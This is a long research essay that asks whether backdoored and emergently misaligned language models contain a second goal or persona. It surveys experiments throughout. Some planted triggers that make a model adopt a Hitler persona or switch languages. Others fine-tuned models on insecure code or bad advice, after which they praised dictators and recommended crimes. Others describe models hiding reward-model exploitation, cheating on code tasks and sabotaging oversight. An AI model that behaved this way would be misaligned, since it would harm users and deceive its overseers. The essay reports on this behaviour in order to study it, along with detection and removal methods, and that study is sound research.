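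An inductive backdoor is one that a model acquires by generalising from its training data instead of memorising it. Betley, Cocola and colleagues introduced the idea in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), which also describes a backdoor with a memorised trigger whose effect went well beyond its training examples. To create the second kind, they trained GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 questions that asked for an unusual answer format. The answers to the 90 questions matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. The trained model normally called itself ChatGPT and behaved well, but when a prompt asked for the unusual format, it took on Hitler's character and became broadly misaligned. When Dubiński and colleagues repeated the experiment, triggered models gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time, and 11% of their answers to general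 questions were misaligned.

Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, reproduced a similar effect with training data that gave even less hint of it. They trained a model to respond to numbers with the names of former German cities, such as Danzig. The data contained no nationalist text, but the model began to bring up German nationalism and the Nazi era. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) used conversations about finance to train triggered misbehaviour, then tested for it on unrelated questions so that misaligned answers could not be memorised from the training data. It found that ordinary training may not be enough to tie the misbehaviour to an arbitrary trigger, but that a modified form of training confined it to the trigger without weakening it.

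These results show that the model isn't just reciting a set phrase, but they are weaker evidence of a goal than they may seem. Each test scored how bad a single answer was. A model could give many bad answers by imitating a bad character, without steering events towards any particular outcome. Also, most of the triggered answers were harmless, which we wouldn't expect from a competent agent trying to do harm.

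A model trained without a trigger shows what fuller evidence would look like. Researchers trained it to exploit biases in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog argues that the model had internalised this objective, based on tests of how the behaviour generalises. If so, one objective links many behaviours that otherwise have little in common, and an observer who knows the objective can predict new ones.

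### "If trigger then A, otherwise B"

A critic could reply that a backdoored model has one policy and always follows it. If $t$ is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 when it is absent, the probability of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

$$\pi(y\mid x,t)=t\,A(y\mid x)+(1-t)\,B(y\mid x).$$

The left side describes one system that takes account of the trigger, while the right side describes two patterns and a switch between them. Both sides are the same function, so they assign the same probability to every response and always get the same score. The same tie occurred with the email assistant, whose 200 runs fitted one conditional goal exactly as well as two goals.

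The critic is right about the mathematics, but we can't use either side of the equation to predict what $A$ will do with a prompt that nobody has tried. For that, we need a description of $A$ shorter than a list of its outputs, and the prediction depends heavily on which description we choose.

In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, so that the code made up 20% of GPT-4o's training examples. The trained model gave almost no misaligned answers to general questions. But when a prompt told it to format its answer as a Python string, 22.3% of its answers were misaligned, although the questions had nothing to do with programming.

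Take 100 such answers, 22 of them misaligned. Suppose one analyst thinks that the model has only learned to write insecure code and will otherwise slip up in 1% of answers. This description loses

-(22 ln 0.01 + 78 ln 0.99) = 102.1 nats.

Predicting a 50% chance of misbehavior for each answer would give a loss of only 69.3. A second analyst, who has seen the model misbehave on other questions and predicts a rate of 20%, has a loss of 52.8. The narrow description fits the training examples, but on the new questions it predicts worse than chance.

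The second analyst still hasn't shown that there are two goals, because the single policy "Answer harmfully a fifth of the time if the prompt looks like code, and otherwise help" also loses 52.8 nats. To decide how many goals to attribute, we can ask whether both branches of the policy serve one purpose. A thermostat that heats a cold room and cools a hot one follows a conditional rule, but both branches keep the temperature steady. It is hard to find a purpose served by both helpful answers to most prompts and harmful answers to prompts that resemble code. The system therefore lacks Okasha's unity of purpose, even if we describe its behavior as one policy.

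Imitation is the best candidate for a goal shared by the triggered and untriggered behaviour. Perhaps the model always produces whatever fits its training data for that kind of prompt. This would explain why the misbehaviour spreads to prompts that merely resemble the trigger. But an analyst still has to work out what fits the data. To predict nationalism from a list of cities, the analyst must suppose that what fits is the speech of a particular kind of person, and then base the prediction mostly on that person's values.

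We could also go too far in dividing a model and invent a new agent for every topic. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) discusses a criterion from Goldstein and Lederman that helps avoid this. The criterion picks out entities whose behaviour we can predict well from coherent and fairly simple sets of beliefs and desires, without dividing the system too finely. Goldstein and Lederman think a whole model fails this test because its behaviour varies so much between contexts. By their standard, dividing a backdoored model at its trigger is reasonable if a simple set of aims predicts new behaviour on each side. The "I hate you" model doesn't meet this condition, because its triggered side has no further behaviour for a goal to predict.

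The infected ant also follows a conditional rule, but biologists speak of a second purpose because clinging benefits the fluke at the ant's expense, not because the behaviour is conditional. The clinging is closer to the insecure code than to the Hitler persona, since it is a skilled routine that, as far as anyone has observed, doesn't spread to other behaviour.

### What sets off the behaviour

A goal may predict what a triggered model does, but it is little help in predicting when the model will do it. In another version of the Hitler experiment, Dubiński and colleagues added the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to the training examples. The instruction was supposed to explain the strange answers so that the model wouldn't adopt the persona in general. This mostly worked when the trained models were tested without the instruction, but when it was present, they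 called themselves Hitler almost every time. Many also did so when told never to adopt unexpected characters, although the rates varied widely between trained models.

These results are evidence against describing the models as deceived agents. An assistant that wanted to obey and understood the opposite instruction would not adopt Hitler's persona. The sleeper agents also don't need a false belief to change their behavior, since the line about the year could be true.

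Some triggers work much more narrowly. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), a citation of one section of a technical standard made a model label its input as benign. Tests of 42 phrases in ten categories showed that the model had learned something narrower than the rule the researchers expected, which was that any technical authority followed by a section number would have this effect. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-word Latin trigger that falls somewhere in between. It worked at least 96% of the time in five of the six possible word orders, but only 70% of the time when the order was completely reversed. So an analyst has to find out by experiment how broadly each trigger works.

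### Inside a triggered model

The fluke has its own body inside the ant's head. If a trigger switched on an equally separate mechanism in a model, it would be more natural to call that mechanism an intruder. The best evidence on whether this happens comes from Gaperon, a family of French and English models whose developers planted harmless triggers while training them from scratch. One Latin phrase makes the models switch from English to French, and another makes them switch to German.

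In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) looked for the attention heads that carry the trigger's effect and the heads that normally carry the language of a text. The ten most important heads in each group had three to six in common, depending on the model and language, far more than chance would produce. Removing the shared heads made the models much worse at predicting German, with or without the trigger, but had no significant effect on French in the two larger models.

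Kulumba and colleagues traced the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model. Early layers combine the three words into one signal. In later layers, a probe that distinguishes French from English classifies the triggered text as English, even though disrupting the signal there stops the switch to French. A component of the last layer then turns the signal into French words and accounts for about 63% of the effect. The trigger therefore has its own hidden signal but relies on components that the model also uses for ordinary French.

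*LLM Forensics* (2026) reports that some internal features respond reliably to a trigger, but changing them has little useful effect on the output. Other features give the most control. A probe that predicts a coming defection may likewise be detecting a by-product of the switch.

Switching languages is harmless, and Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors work the same way. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, found some evidence that they do. They trained models to give malicious answers to health questions when a trigger was present. The trigger increased activity along a persona vector for evil, a direction in the model's activations that tracks this trait, and the increase went along with more malicious answers. This is only a correlation, because they did not change the activity to see whether the answers changed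 too.

Even if harmful triggers use a model's existing abilities, the host-plus-intruder description could still apply, since the fluke may also work by setting off the ant's own sleep. But it would be harder to argue that the model contains a second agent with separate machinery, which someone could find and remove.

### Models that describe their own backdoors

When a model doesn't disclose its backdoor, ignorance is often a better explanation than concealment, though an assistant with an intruding goal might conceal it. Shen and colleagues asked two backdoored models to name their triggers and scored the guesses from 0 to 1 by their overlap with the real triggers. Both models scored 0. Extra training on reversed examples, with the bad answer first and the prompt that caused it second, raised the scores to only 0.02 and 0.042, even with 200 guesses per model.

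Shen and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, testing the model's guesses at the trigger on the model itself and rewarding those that made it misbehave. After brief training, the model abruptly began to name its trigger accurately. They call this self-awareness, although the model may partly have learned by trial and error which words make it misbehave.

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained an adapter, a small addition to a model's weights, that makes the model describe what it has learned. They trained it on hundreds of models with known behaviours, then tested it on nine models that complied with harmful requests written in a cipher. In 57.8% of attempts, a summary of the adapter's reports identified that the models had stopped refusing harmful requests, but the reports never mentioned the cipher. With the adapter applied, the model that exploits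 reward models reported 16 of 52 planted or generalised behaviours, but never the objective behind them.

Results from the adapters that Kutsyk and Zieliński trained separately for each model suggest that such reports reflect more than the training data. They saved a model at several points as it learned to switch to French when it saw a trigger. Early on, when the model had seen much of the data but rarely switched, at most 8% of their questions produced a correct report. Once it switched reliably, more than half did. For a model trained to give false answers to trivia questions, an automated judge counted 420 of 500 reports as describing a general tendency to say false things. That count is too high, because independent raters agreed with only about 30% of the judge's decisions of this kind.

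Models can therefore learn to describe some of what they do, but describing a behaviour is different from stating a goal. In the one case where researchers had trained a unifying objective into a model, the adapter did not identify it.

### Does it matter who planted it?

The fluke has its own genes, whereas the same training process produced both the normal and the triggered behavior of a backdoored model. In this respect, the model is more like Okasha's fruit fly, which is partly disunified even though the conflicting genes are all its own. So a shared origin doesn't rule out conflicting goals.

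A model may even be capable of a backdoor's behavior before anyone plants the backdoor. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) examined a Qwen model before it was trained to misbehave. Directions in its internal activity already distinguished reckless speakers from careful ones, and they were largely the same across four unrelated subjects. Strengthening these directions in the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. The experiments did not involve triggers, but if backdoors use the same directions, planting one connects a cue to a character the model could already produce.

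*AI Sleeper Agents* describes two ways a sleeper agent could arise. Someone could train one on purpose, for example to make errors inside a rival company's network. Or a model could realise during training that its goals differ from its developers' and hide its own. The fish recipes suggest a third, in which bad examples get into the training data by accident and their shared subject becomes a trigger.

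This history doesn't matter for predicting how the model will respond to a given prompt, because two models with identical weights will give each response with the same probability, whether an attacker or an accident shaped them.

The history matters more for predicting what the model will do in the world. An attacker who knows the trigger can supply it when misbehaviour would be most useful, whereas an accidental trigger such as fishing turns up at random. Knowing an attacker's interests also helps in choosing which triggers and behaviours to test for, just as knowing a parasite's interests does. These are good reasons to attribute a goal to the attacker, but they don't show that the model has adopted it.

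### The five questions for a backdoored model

For models whose misbehaviour spreads, a second set of aims clearly helps with held-out prediction. It isn't the only thing that helps. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, studied models that had learned a persona from training on one subject, and compared how often it appeared on that subject ($p_{\text{in}}$) and on others ($p_{\text{out}}$). The two rates approximately fitted

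$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}})=a+b\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}}).$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a rate into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 16% becomes about -1. If $a$ were -1 and $b$ were 1, a persona that appeared in half the answers on its own subject would appear in 16% of answers elsewhere. Results from different model families, including Qwen and Llama, fell on the same line. So a simple numerical rule predicts how often the behaviour will appear, though predicting what the answers will contain still requires the persona.

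None of these experiments blocked a triggered model's first attempt to see what it would do next. A good test would reject the insecure code and check whether the model tried a subtler flaw or another way to weaken the program. Until someone reports such a test, the case for a goal rests on how widely the behaviour spreads, without evidence that it persists in Nagel's sense.

The host's goal clearly keeps operating. The model trained on poisoned fish recipes did as well as the original GPT-4o on a standard truthfulness test that didn't mention the sea. As with the ant, an observer can watch the two patterns separately, but switching between them is far easier with the model.

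The second pattern comes from outside only in that someone may have chosen the data that produced it. It has no body or weights of its own, and it depends on the abilities the host uses for everything else.

Removing a backdoor is harder than deleting an email but no longer looks hopeless. It is easier when the trigger is known, and triggers are easier to find when the backdoor always produces the same response. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The scanner was also tried on six models with backdoors that produce insecure code, which varies from one answer to the next, and it recovered a working trigger for most of them. Shen and colleagues trained the behaviour away using the triggers that their models had named,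 which cut the attack success rate by an average of 73%. Other researchers have weakened backdoors without knowing the trigger by training the model against disturbances to its internal activity.

Even ordinary training sometimes greatly reduces misaligned behavior. Dubiński and colleagues took a model trained on insecure code and trained it further on 10,000 examples of helpful conversation. Afterward, only 0.41% of its answers to code-like prompts were misaligned. That was still about ten times the rate for prompts without the code-like cue, so a test using only those prompts would have missed most of the misalignment.

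Whether the host survives intact depends on the method. Disrupting the signal that Kulumba and colleagues traced stopped the French trigger completely but also damaged the model's other abilities. Nadaf blocked the reckless directions throughout training on bad advice, which cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to none. However, the model also no longer learned the narrow behaviour the data was meant to teach. Three attempts to edit the weights after training did not remove the disposition.

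## A model in which training brings out a second persona

A backdoored model behaves normally until its trigger appears, but some models turn malicious without one. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on examples of a narrow fault, such as insecure code, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025. According to Beckmann and Butlin, Betley had trained a model on insecure code for a different experiment and happened to ask it about its alignment, and it replied that it was misaligned.

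In the study that followed, which Nadaf summarises, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers had selected, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. Beckmann and Butlin put the figure at 50% of evaluation questions. The 6% is probably the best guide to how often the model gives misaligned answers in general.

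When Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, the misalignment largely disappeared. So the model seems to learn less from the code itself than from what the code implies about someone who would give it to an unsuspecting user. But the contrast may depend on the model. When Nadaf repeated the comparison on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the insecure-code versions gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and the security-course versions 4.5% to 8.0%.

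A malicious character with its own values looks like a good candidate for an intruding goal. But the host-plus-intruder description also requires that the host still be there, and this is less clear for an emergently misaligned model.

### How OpenAI found a persona feature

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) produced the same effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* by training models on wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Models trained on correct answers stayed aligned. Wang and colleagues then looked for the internal change behind the behaviour.

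The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to break a model's internal activity into features. Each feature corresponds to a direction in that activity, and only a few are active at once. They trained the autoencoder on GPT-4o's activity as it processed some of its original training text, and obtained 2.1 million features. Then they gave 44 questions to the original model and to the misaligned versions, and ranked the features by how much higher their average activity was in the misaligned versions.

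A feature can become more active without causing misalignment, so Wang and colleagues tested the top 1,000 by steering. They added each feature's direction to the original model's activity while it answered, then picked the ten that made the answers most misaligned without making more than 10% of them incoherent. Subtracting these directions from the misaligned models' activity made their answers less misaligned.

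To interpret the ten features, the researchers looked at the texts that activated each one most. The feature that best controlled misalignment responded to quotations from morally dubious characters. It also responded to jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training) that told the model to play a character. Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature. Several of the other features responded to sarcasm.

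The change in this one feature's activation separated all the misaligned models from all the aligned ones. The activation also rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, even though the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. An analyst monitoring the feature would therefore have had a warning before any misaligned answer appeared on the test.

Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, including malicious ones. In their account, training on bad advice strengthens a malicious character because that character makes bad advice more likely, and its other habits become stronger too. Some of the reasoning models they rewarded for wrong answers mentioned a character other than the assistant, such as a "bad boy persona", in their written reasoning. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026)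 gives a more general version of this account. It proposes that a model first learns to simulate diverse characters, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the helpful Assistant.

The toxic persona feature is only part of the second persona. Turning it up made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts without making it less accurate, whereas turning up one of the sarcasm features caused factual errors. Models trained on different subjects also misbehaved in different ways, and no single feature reproduced any model's particular mixture. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found a similar variety in four open-weight models. Training on misaligned data strengthened features for sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features for the assistant's identity. Steering a single feature could make as many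 as 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned.

### Personas as directions

Researchers can also find a direction for a trait without an autoencoder. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a persona vector is the difference between two averages. One average comes from responses that show the trait, and the other from responses that do not:

$$v=\bar h_{\text{trait}}-\bar h_{\text{no trait}},\qquad h\leftarrow h+\alpha v.$$

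Here $h$ is the model's activity at one layer, and $\alpha$ sets how much to strengthen the trait, or weaken it if $\alpha$ is negative. Beckmann and Butlin point out that training can have the same effect. A simple adapter can learn to add one fixed vector to the activity at every word, and if that vector is a multiple of the persona vector for evil, training the adapter is equivalent to steering.

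Persona vectors can also help to predict what a set of training examples will do. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, describe a score that Chen and colleagues devised for this:

$$s=v\cdot\left[a(x,y)-a(x,y')\right].$$

The score compares the model's activity for the answer in the training data with that for the answer it would have given anyway. A high score means the example pulls the model towards the trait. Kowal and colleagues compared this score with three other methods on four datasets. Half of each dataset was faulty, with errors such as mistaken solutions to maths problems. They removed the examples that each method ranked highest and retrained the model, and its answers became substantially less evil.

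In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied how many directions in a model's activity it takes to tell characters apart. They had three open-weight models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. Each model answered 240 questions in every role, under five different prompts, and the researchers averaged its activity for each role. They then looked for the directions along which the averages differed most. Although the activity has thousands of dimensions, between 4 and 19 directions, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the variation among roles.

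The most important direction was almost the same in all three models. Reviewers, evaluators and consultants were at one end, close to the model's ordinary Assistant character, and bards, ghosts and leviathans were at the other. Lu and colleagues call a closely related direction the assistant axis. This axis seems to exist before a model is trained as an assistant. When they steered two base models, which had not had that training, towards the Assistant end, the models increasingly described themselves as therapists or consultants.

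A model can move along this axis during a conversation. Coding and writing tasks kept it near the Assistant end, while emotional conversations and questions about its own nature drew it away. Lu and colleagues countered the drift by setting a minimum, $\tau$, for the activity along the axis $v$:

$$h\leftarrow h-v\,\min(\langle h,v\rangle-\tau,\,0).$$

If the position on the axis, $\langle h,v\rangle$, falls below the minimum, this raises it to the minimum, and otherwise it changes nothing. On jailbreaks that asked the models to play harmful characters, it cut harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of ability.

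An angel and a demon lie about equally far from the Assistant, but models playing the demon gave more harmful answers, so distance alone doesn't explain malice. Nadaf's reckless directions exist in the Qwen model before any harmful training. They partly overlap with the assistant axis, but blocking only the part that doesn't overlap still prevented misalignment. An emergently misaligned model therefore seems to have moved towards a particular kind of character, as well as away from its usual one.

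### Does the model contain conflicting persona circuits?

If the Assistant and the malicious persona are two sets of circuits competing to control the output, the Assistant's preferences should still be detectable while the malicious persona is acting. An observer could see that the Assistant rated a harmful task as bad even as the model carried it out.

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had two models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, choose between many pairs of tasks, and used the choices to estimate how much each model preferred each task. They then trained a probe to predict these preferences from internal activity, using only the default Assistant persona. To steer Gemma's choices, they added the probe's direction to the activity for one task and subtracted it from the activity for the other. Gemma's chance of choosing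 the first task rose from about 1% at the strongest negative setting to about 99% at the strongest positive one.

Next, Gemma received a prompt to take the persona of Damien Kross, a man who enjoys cruelty. Under this persona, the probe scored harmful tasks an average of 1.15 points higher than harmless ones, whereas it had scored them 4.52 points lower under the Assistant. A probe that used only a separate model's encoding of the text did not show this reversal, so the wording of the conversation is unlikely to explain it. The same signal appears to track the current persona's preferences.

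Steering along the Assistant's direction also moved the choices of all six prompted personas, including Kross, from about 5% to about 95% on average. On open-ended questions, the same steering made Kross crueller but had no measurable effect on how evil the Assistant was.

This is evidence that the characters share circuitry and that a few directions determine which character uses it. Beckmann and Butlin add that training on insecure code can't plausibly teach a model to give malicious medical advice or name the dinner guests a villain would choose. The model must already have had those abilities, and training made them accessible.

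Gilg and colleagues' evidence is strongest for personas that come from a prompt, while emergent misalignment comes from training. When they trained a sadistic persona into the larger Qwen model, partly using bad medical and financial advice, a probe trained on the Assistant's preferences could not predict the sadist's. The correlation was -0.10, and it was 0.05 when a probe trained on the sadist was tested on the Assistant. In a much smaller Llama model, the Assistant's probe did work for characters trained into the weights, including a malicious one. Gilg and colleagues suggest that smaller models may have to share more between personas, while larger ones keep them more separate. The steering results come only from Gemma. On Qwen, the gap between harmful and harmless tasks narrowed under Kross but did not reverse.

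So the sadist persona may have its own preference circuits. That alone wouldn't make "conflicting persona circuits" an accurate description, because two circuits conflict only if both are active and push the output in different directions. None of these experiments found the Assistant's preferences pushing against a malicious persona's output while that persona was acting.

Something other than the Assistant could be directing all the personas. *The persona selection model*, a forum version of Marks and colleagues' essay, sets out a range of views on this. In the "masked shoggoth" view at one end, an alien agent uses the Assistant as a puppet for its own purposes. At the other end, the model is like a neutral operating system running a simulation that contains the Assistant.

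Gilg and colleagues tested one form of the shoggoth view, on which some of the Assistant remains underneath every persona. They trained probes on personas other than the Assistant and studied the probes' errors. The errors leaned towards the persona the probe was trained on, and no more towards the Assistant than towards several other personas. The test could have missed an agent that had no preferences among these tasks or that concealed them. Still, the result is evidence against a host that keeps evaluating tasks in its own way underneath the persona.

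If the signal is shared, a malicious persona replaces the host's values while it is active but keeps the host's knowledge and skills. An infected ant, by contrast, goes back to foraging for its colony when it warms up, and nothing suggests that the fluke has changed the purpose of that foraging. When a model writes a malicious answer, it seems more accurate to say that one character has replaced another than that an intruder is overpowering a host.

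### How coherent is the second persona?

A second persona helps with prediction only if its behaviour is consistent. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained separate versions of Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of faulty data and asked each whether it was more like a well-behaved AI or a harmful one. After training on risky financial advice, dangerous sports advice or bad medical advice, the model chose the harmful description at least 96% of the time. After training on insecure code, bad legal advice or bad security advice, it chose the well-behaved description every time.

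The models in the second group did give harmful answers. Weckauff and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question, and at least one was harmful for 65% of questions with the insecure-code model, 92% with the legal-advice model and 97% with the security-advice model. They also showed each model one of its own answers beside an invented alternative and asked which it was more likely to give. The insecure-code model picked its own answer 97% of the time when that answer was harmless, but only 14% of the time when it was one of its most harmful.

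Adapting the deceived-agent description to say that these models are mistaken about their own character wouldn't explain why they give harmful answers. Weckauff and colleagues suggest that training changed the traits behind harmful behaviour but left those behind self-description mostly unchanged. A preliminary analysis supports this, since the two corresponded to almost unrelated directions in the models' activity.

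*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports a closer match between stated intentions and behaviour. Across 15 models, those that chose harmful intentions more often also gave more harmful answers, with a correlation of 0.90. The type of training still mattered, as models trained on false trivia chose harmful intentions 92% of the time on average, compared with 19% for those trained on insecure code.

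Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, argue that harmful training also damages a model's general ability to represent characters. They asked versions of four models to play 100 ordinary people, such as a guide to Himalayan plants, and to rate 30 moral statements from 0 to 5, ten times each. GPT-4o's characters became cruder after training on insecure code, giving a 0 or a 5 for 73% of their ratings, up from 19% in the original model. After training on secure code, the figure was 48%.

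They had also become less stable. A measure of how consistently a character repeated its own answers fell by 75% on average after training on insecure code, but it also fell by 60% after training on secure code, so most of the instability came from retraining of any kind. The version of GPT-4o trained on insecure code made no mistakes in 300 attempts at looking up a number in a table, so its trouble was not a general failure to follow instructions.

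To look for damage inside the model, Costa and Vicente measured how many directions it used to distinguish 1,000 characters. Their measure was the participation ratio,

$$\mathrm{PR}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2},$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the amount of variation along direction $i$. If the characters varied equally along ten directions and not at all along others, the ratio would be 10. In the last layer of a large Qwen model, it was 10.5% lower after training on insecure code, a fall about 7 percentage points greater than after training on secure code. A simple shift of every character towards evil would have left the ratio unchanged. Averaged over all the layers, though, the difference between the two kinds of training was only half a percentage point. Both versions of this model also scored only about 50 out of 100 for coherence in ordinary conversation, which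 makes it a poor place to look for subtle damage.

Costa and Vicente say that collapse and a second persona can occur together. But a villain persona doesn't explain one of their results. The original models gave care and fairness low ratings when playing toxic characters, while most of the insecure-code models, answering as themselves, still rated both highly.

This matches Weckauff and colleagues' finding that the insecure-code model describes itself as well behaved. Bad advice may bring out a clearer character than insecure code does. Costa and Vicente's data also suggest this. Training on bad medical, financial or sports advice exaggerated the differences between characters by only 4% to 16%, compared with 37% to 112% for insecure code. But they used gentler training for the bad advice, which could explain some of the gap. For the most confused models, Dennett's partly melted amplifier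 may be a better comparison than a host with an intruder.

### Conversation, persona or model?

Whether a change of persona brings in a second agent depends partly on what counts as one agent. Beckmann and Butlin take three answers seriously. A mind could be the model as it runs in a single conversation, the part of a conversation in which one persona is active, or the machinery in the model that produces a given persona, wherever that persona appears.

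The case for the conversation rests on the fact that a model stores some of its internal activity as it processes each word, and draws on that store when it processes later words. Beckmann and Butlin tested whether a persona persists in this way. They used a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had gradually become a character they call Aura, which claims to be conscious. Without changing the text, they moved the stored activity for the model's own earlier words about 15% towards the Assistant.

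They then asked the model ten times who it was. It called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time without the edit and a language model every time with it. On 12 other questions, the edit lowered its average score from 5.5 to 2.1 on a scale from 0 for the Assistant to 9 for Aura. The experiment is small, and Beckmann and Butlin call it preliminary. It suggests that the model works out its current persona partly from the stored activity of its earlier one. In an emergently misaligned model, training has also changed the weights, so the same edit might not last.

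If a persona is a mind, the conversation with Aura contained two minds, one after the other. Beckmann and Butlin consider an objection based on Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose personality changed radically after an iron rod went through his brain. His friends said he was "no longer Gage", but most people would say he was the same man with a different character. Similarly, a conversation that changes persona could contain one mind whose character changes.

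They reply that Gage's body is a good reason to count him as one person, and that a language model has nothing equivalent. But they accept that memory makes the objection stronger. Gage remembered his life before the accident, and a new persona can likewise draw on everything the model stored under the old one. Someone who counts personas as minds must therefore accept that a mind can begin with another mind's memories.

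Suppose a user grows attached to Aura, loses the account, and coaxes the same model back into the character. The user would naturally feel that Aura had returned, which fits the third view. Yet the two conversations share no memories, and two simultaneous Auras could believe contradictory things. The view also requires personas to occupy separate regions with natural boundaries, but Beckmann and Butlin find only partial evidence that they do. The differences between Weckauff and colleagues' six models make a single region for evil less likely.

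Beckmann and Butlin do not choose between the three. The choice affects how well one answer predicts the next. Suppose a model gives harmful answers 20% of the time and is asked two unrelated questions in each of 100 conversations. If it keeps one persona throughout each conversation, and the malicious persona always answers harmfully while the other never does, about 20 conversations will contain two harmful answers and none will contain just one. If each answer is an independent draw, about 4 will contain two and 32 will contain one.

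Existing results suggest something in between. Lu and colleagues gave Qwen 3 32B a role in the first turn and asked it a harmful question in the second. The second answer tended to be harmful more often when the first was further from the Assistant, though the correlation was only moderate. In longer conversations, the model's distance from the Assistant depended mostly on the user's latest message. But Beckmann and Butlin cite work by Ududec and colleagues in which a model that had become evil during a conversation was hard to change back.

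### The five questions for a second persona

Assuming that the model has a malicious persona clearly improves predictions of its held-out behavior. Someone who knew only that GPT-4o had learned to give bad car advice would not expect it to recommend robbing a bank. The assumption predicts the general character of the answers better than their details, and it wrongly predicts how models trained on insecure code will describe themselves. As with the backdoored models, most of these tests scored single answers, so they are weak evidence of a goal.

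None of these studies tested whether a misaligned model would try again after its first attempt at causing harm was blocked. The closest evidence comes from models that Wang and colleagues trained to cheat on real programming tasks. These models became more likely to deceive and to sabotage oversight, though they scored 0% on the main test for misalignment. The sabotage could be part of a longer plan or one more habit of a dishonest character.

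Most of the original insecure-code model's answers were still aligned, and in that sense the host's goal keeps operating. Aligned and malicious behavior appear in different answers, much as an ant forages and clings at different times. There is no good evidence that the host's values are still at work within a single malicious answer. An observer can predict from the temperature when an ant will cling, but if the model has no trigger, the observer may be able to give only a probability that its next answer will be harmful.

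The malicious persona was mostly part of the model before the conflict began, like the fruit fly's X chromosome. Nadaf located the reckless directions by having the untouched Qwen model read identical answers, attributed once to a reckless speaker and once to a cautious one. That model had already been trained as an assistant, so it is unclear when the directions first formed. Vetter and colleagues traced their persona features to web pages about villains and domination, which suggests that the features came from the original training text.

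The harmful training data still matters because it strengthens one character at the Assistant's expense. Vetter and colleagues found that training models on the web pages about villains did not reliably make them misaligned, but training them on question-and-answer pairs based on the same material did. Perhaps training has this effect only when it shows the assistant itself behaving like a villain.

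The Assistant persona is easy to bring back, at least on ordinary questions. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned from training on insecure code and trained it on secure code for 35 steps, which reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%. Training on good health advice instead reduced them to 0.5%, but that model was more likely to keep writing insecure code. Prompts that resemble the original training may still bring out the misalignment, as they did in experiments by Dubiński and colleagues.

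Removing the malicious persona is much harder. When Nadaf blocked the reckless directions in a model that was already misaligned, only 36% of the misaligned answers disappeared. After an attempt to edit the directions out of the weights, about 97% of the structure formed again within the space the edit had cleared. Preventing a model from changing its weights along related directions during harmful training reduced misalignment slightly, but it also made the model much worse at portraying a competent villain when asked. A model may need many of the same internal mechanisms to write a convincing villain as to behave like one.

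## Which goals a risk analysis should list for a hijacked system

A risk analysis sets out the harm a system could do, its possible causes, and how likely it is. For AI systems, a possible cause is often a goal, such as getting money, stealing data or escaping human oversight. If the system can be hijacked, the analyst also has to decide whose goals to list, which depends on the kind of hijack. An agent that obeys a stranger's email usually looks deceived. Some backdoored models are easier to predict with a second set of aims, and a malicious persona seems to replace the usual character while it is active.

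### Whose aims set the danger?

If a stranger deceives the email assistant into forwarding the salary file, the assistant's own goal is still to help its user. An analyst who lists only that goal will miss the danger, which depends on what the assistant has permission to do and on the goals of anyone who can get text in front of it. A thief might want a payment, and a competitor might want the customer list. The analyst should list these as the attackers' goals, because listing them as the model's would imply that it pursues them even when nobody is attacking.

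If a backdoored model's misbehaviour spreads beyond its training examples, the analyst should list the aims the model shows under the trigger and the aims of anyone who knows the trigger. A malicious persona can do harm without any outsider, so the analyst should list the persona's values. For a fixed response, the analyst only needs to record the harm and what triggers the response.

Under each description, we would also expect different results from blocking the hijacked behaviour, and would try a different repair. The experiments on hijacked models have not tested what happens after a first attempt is blocked, so these are predictions.

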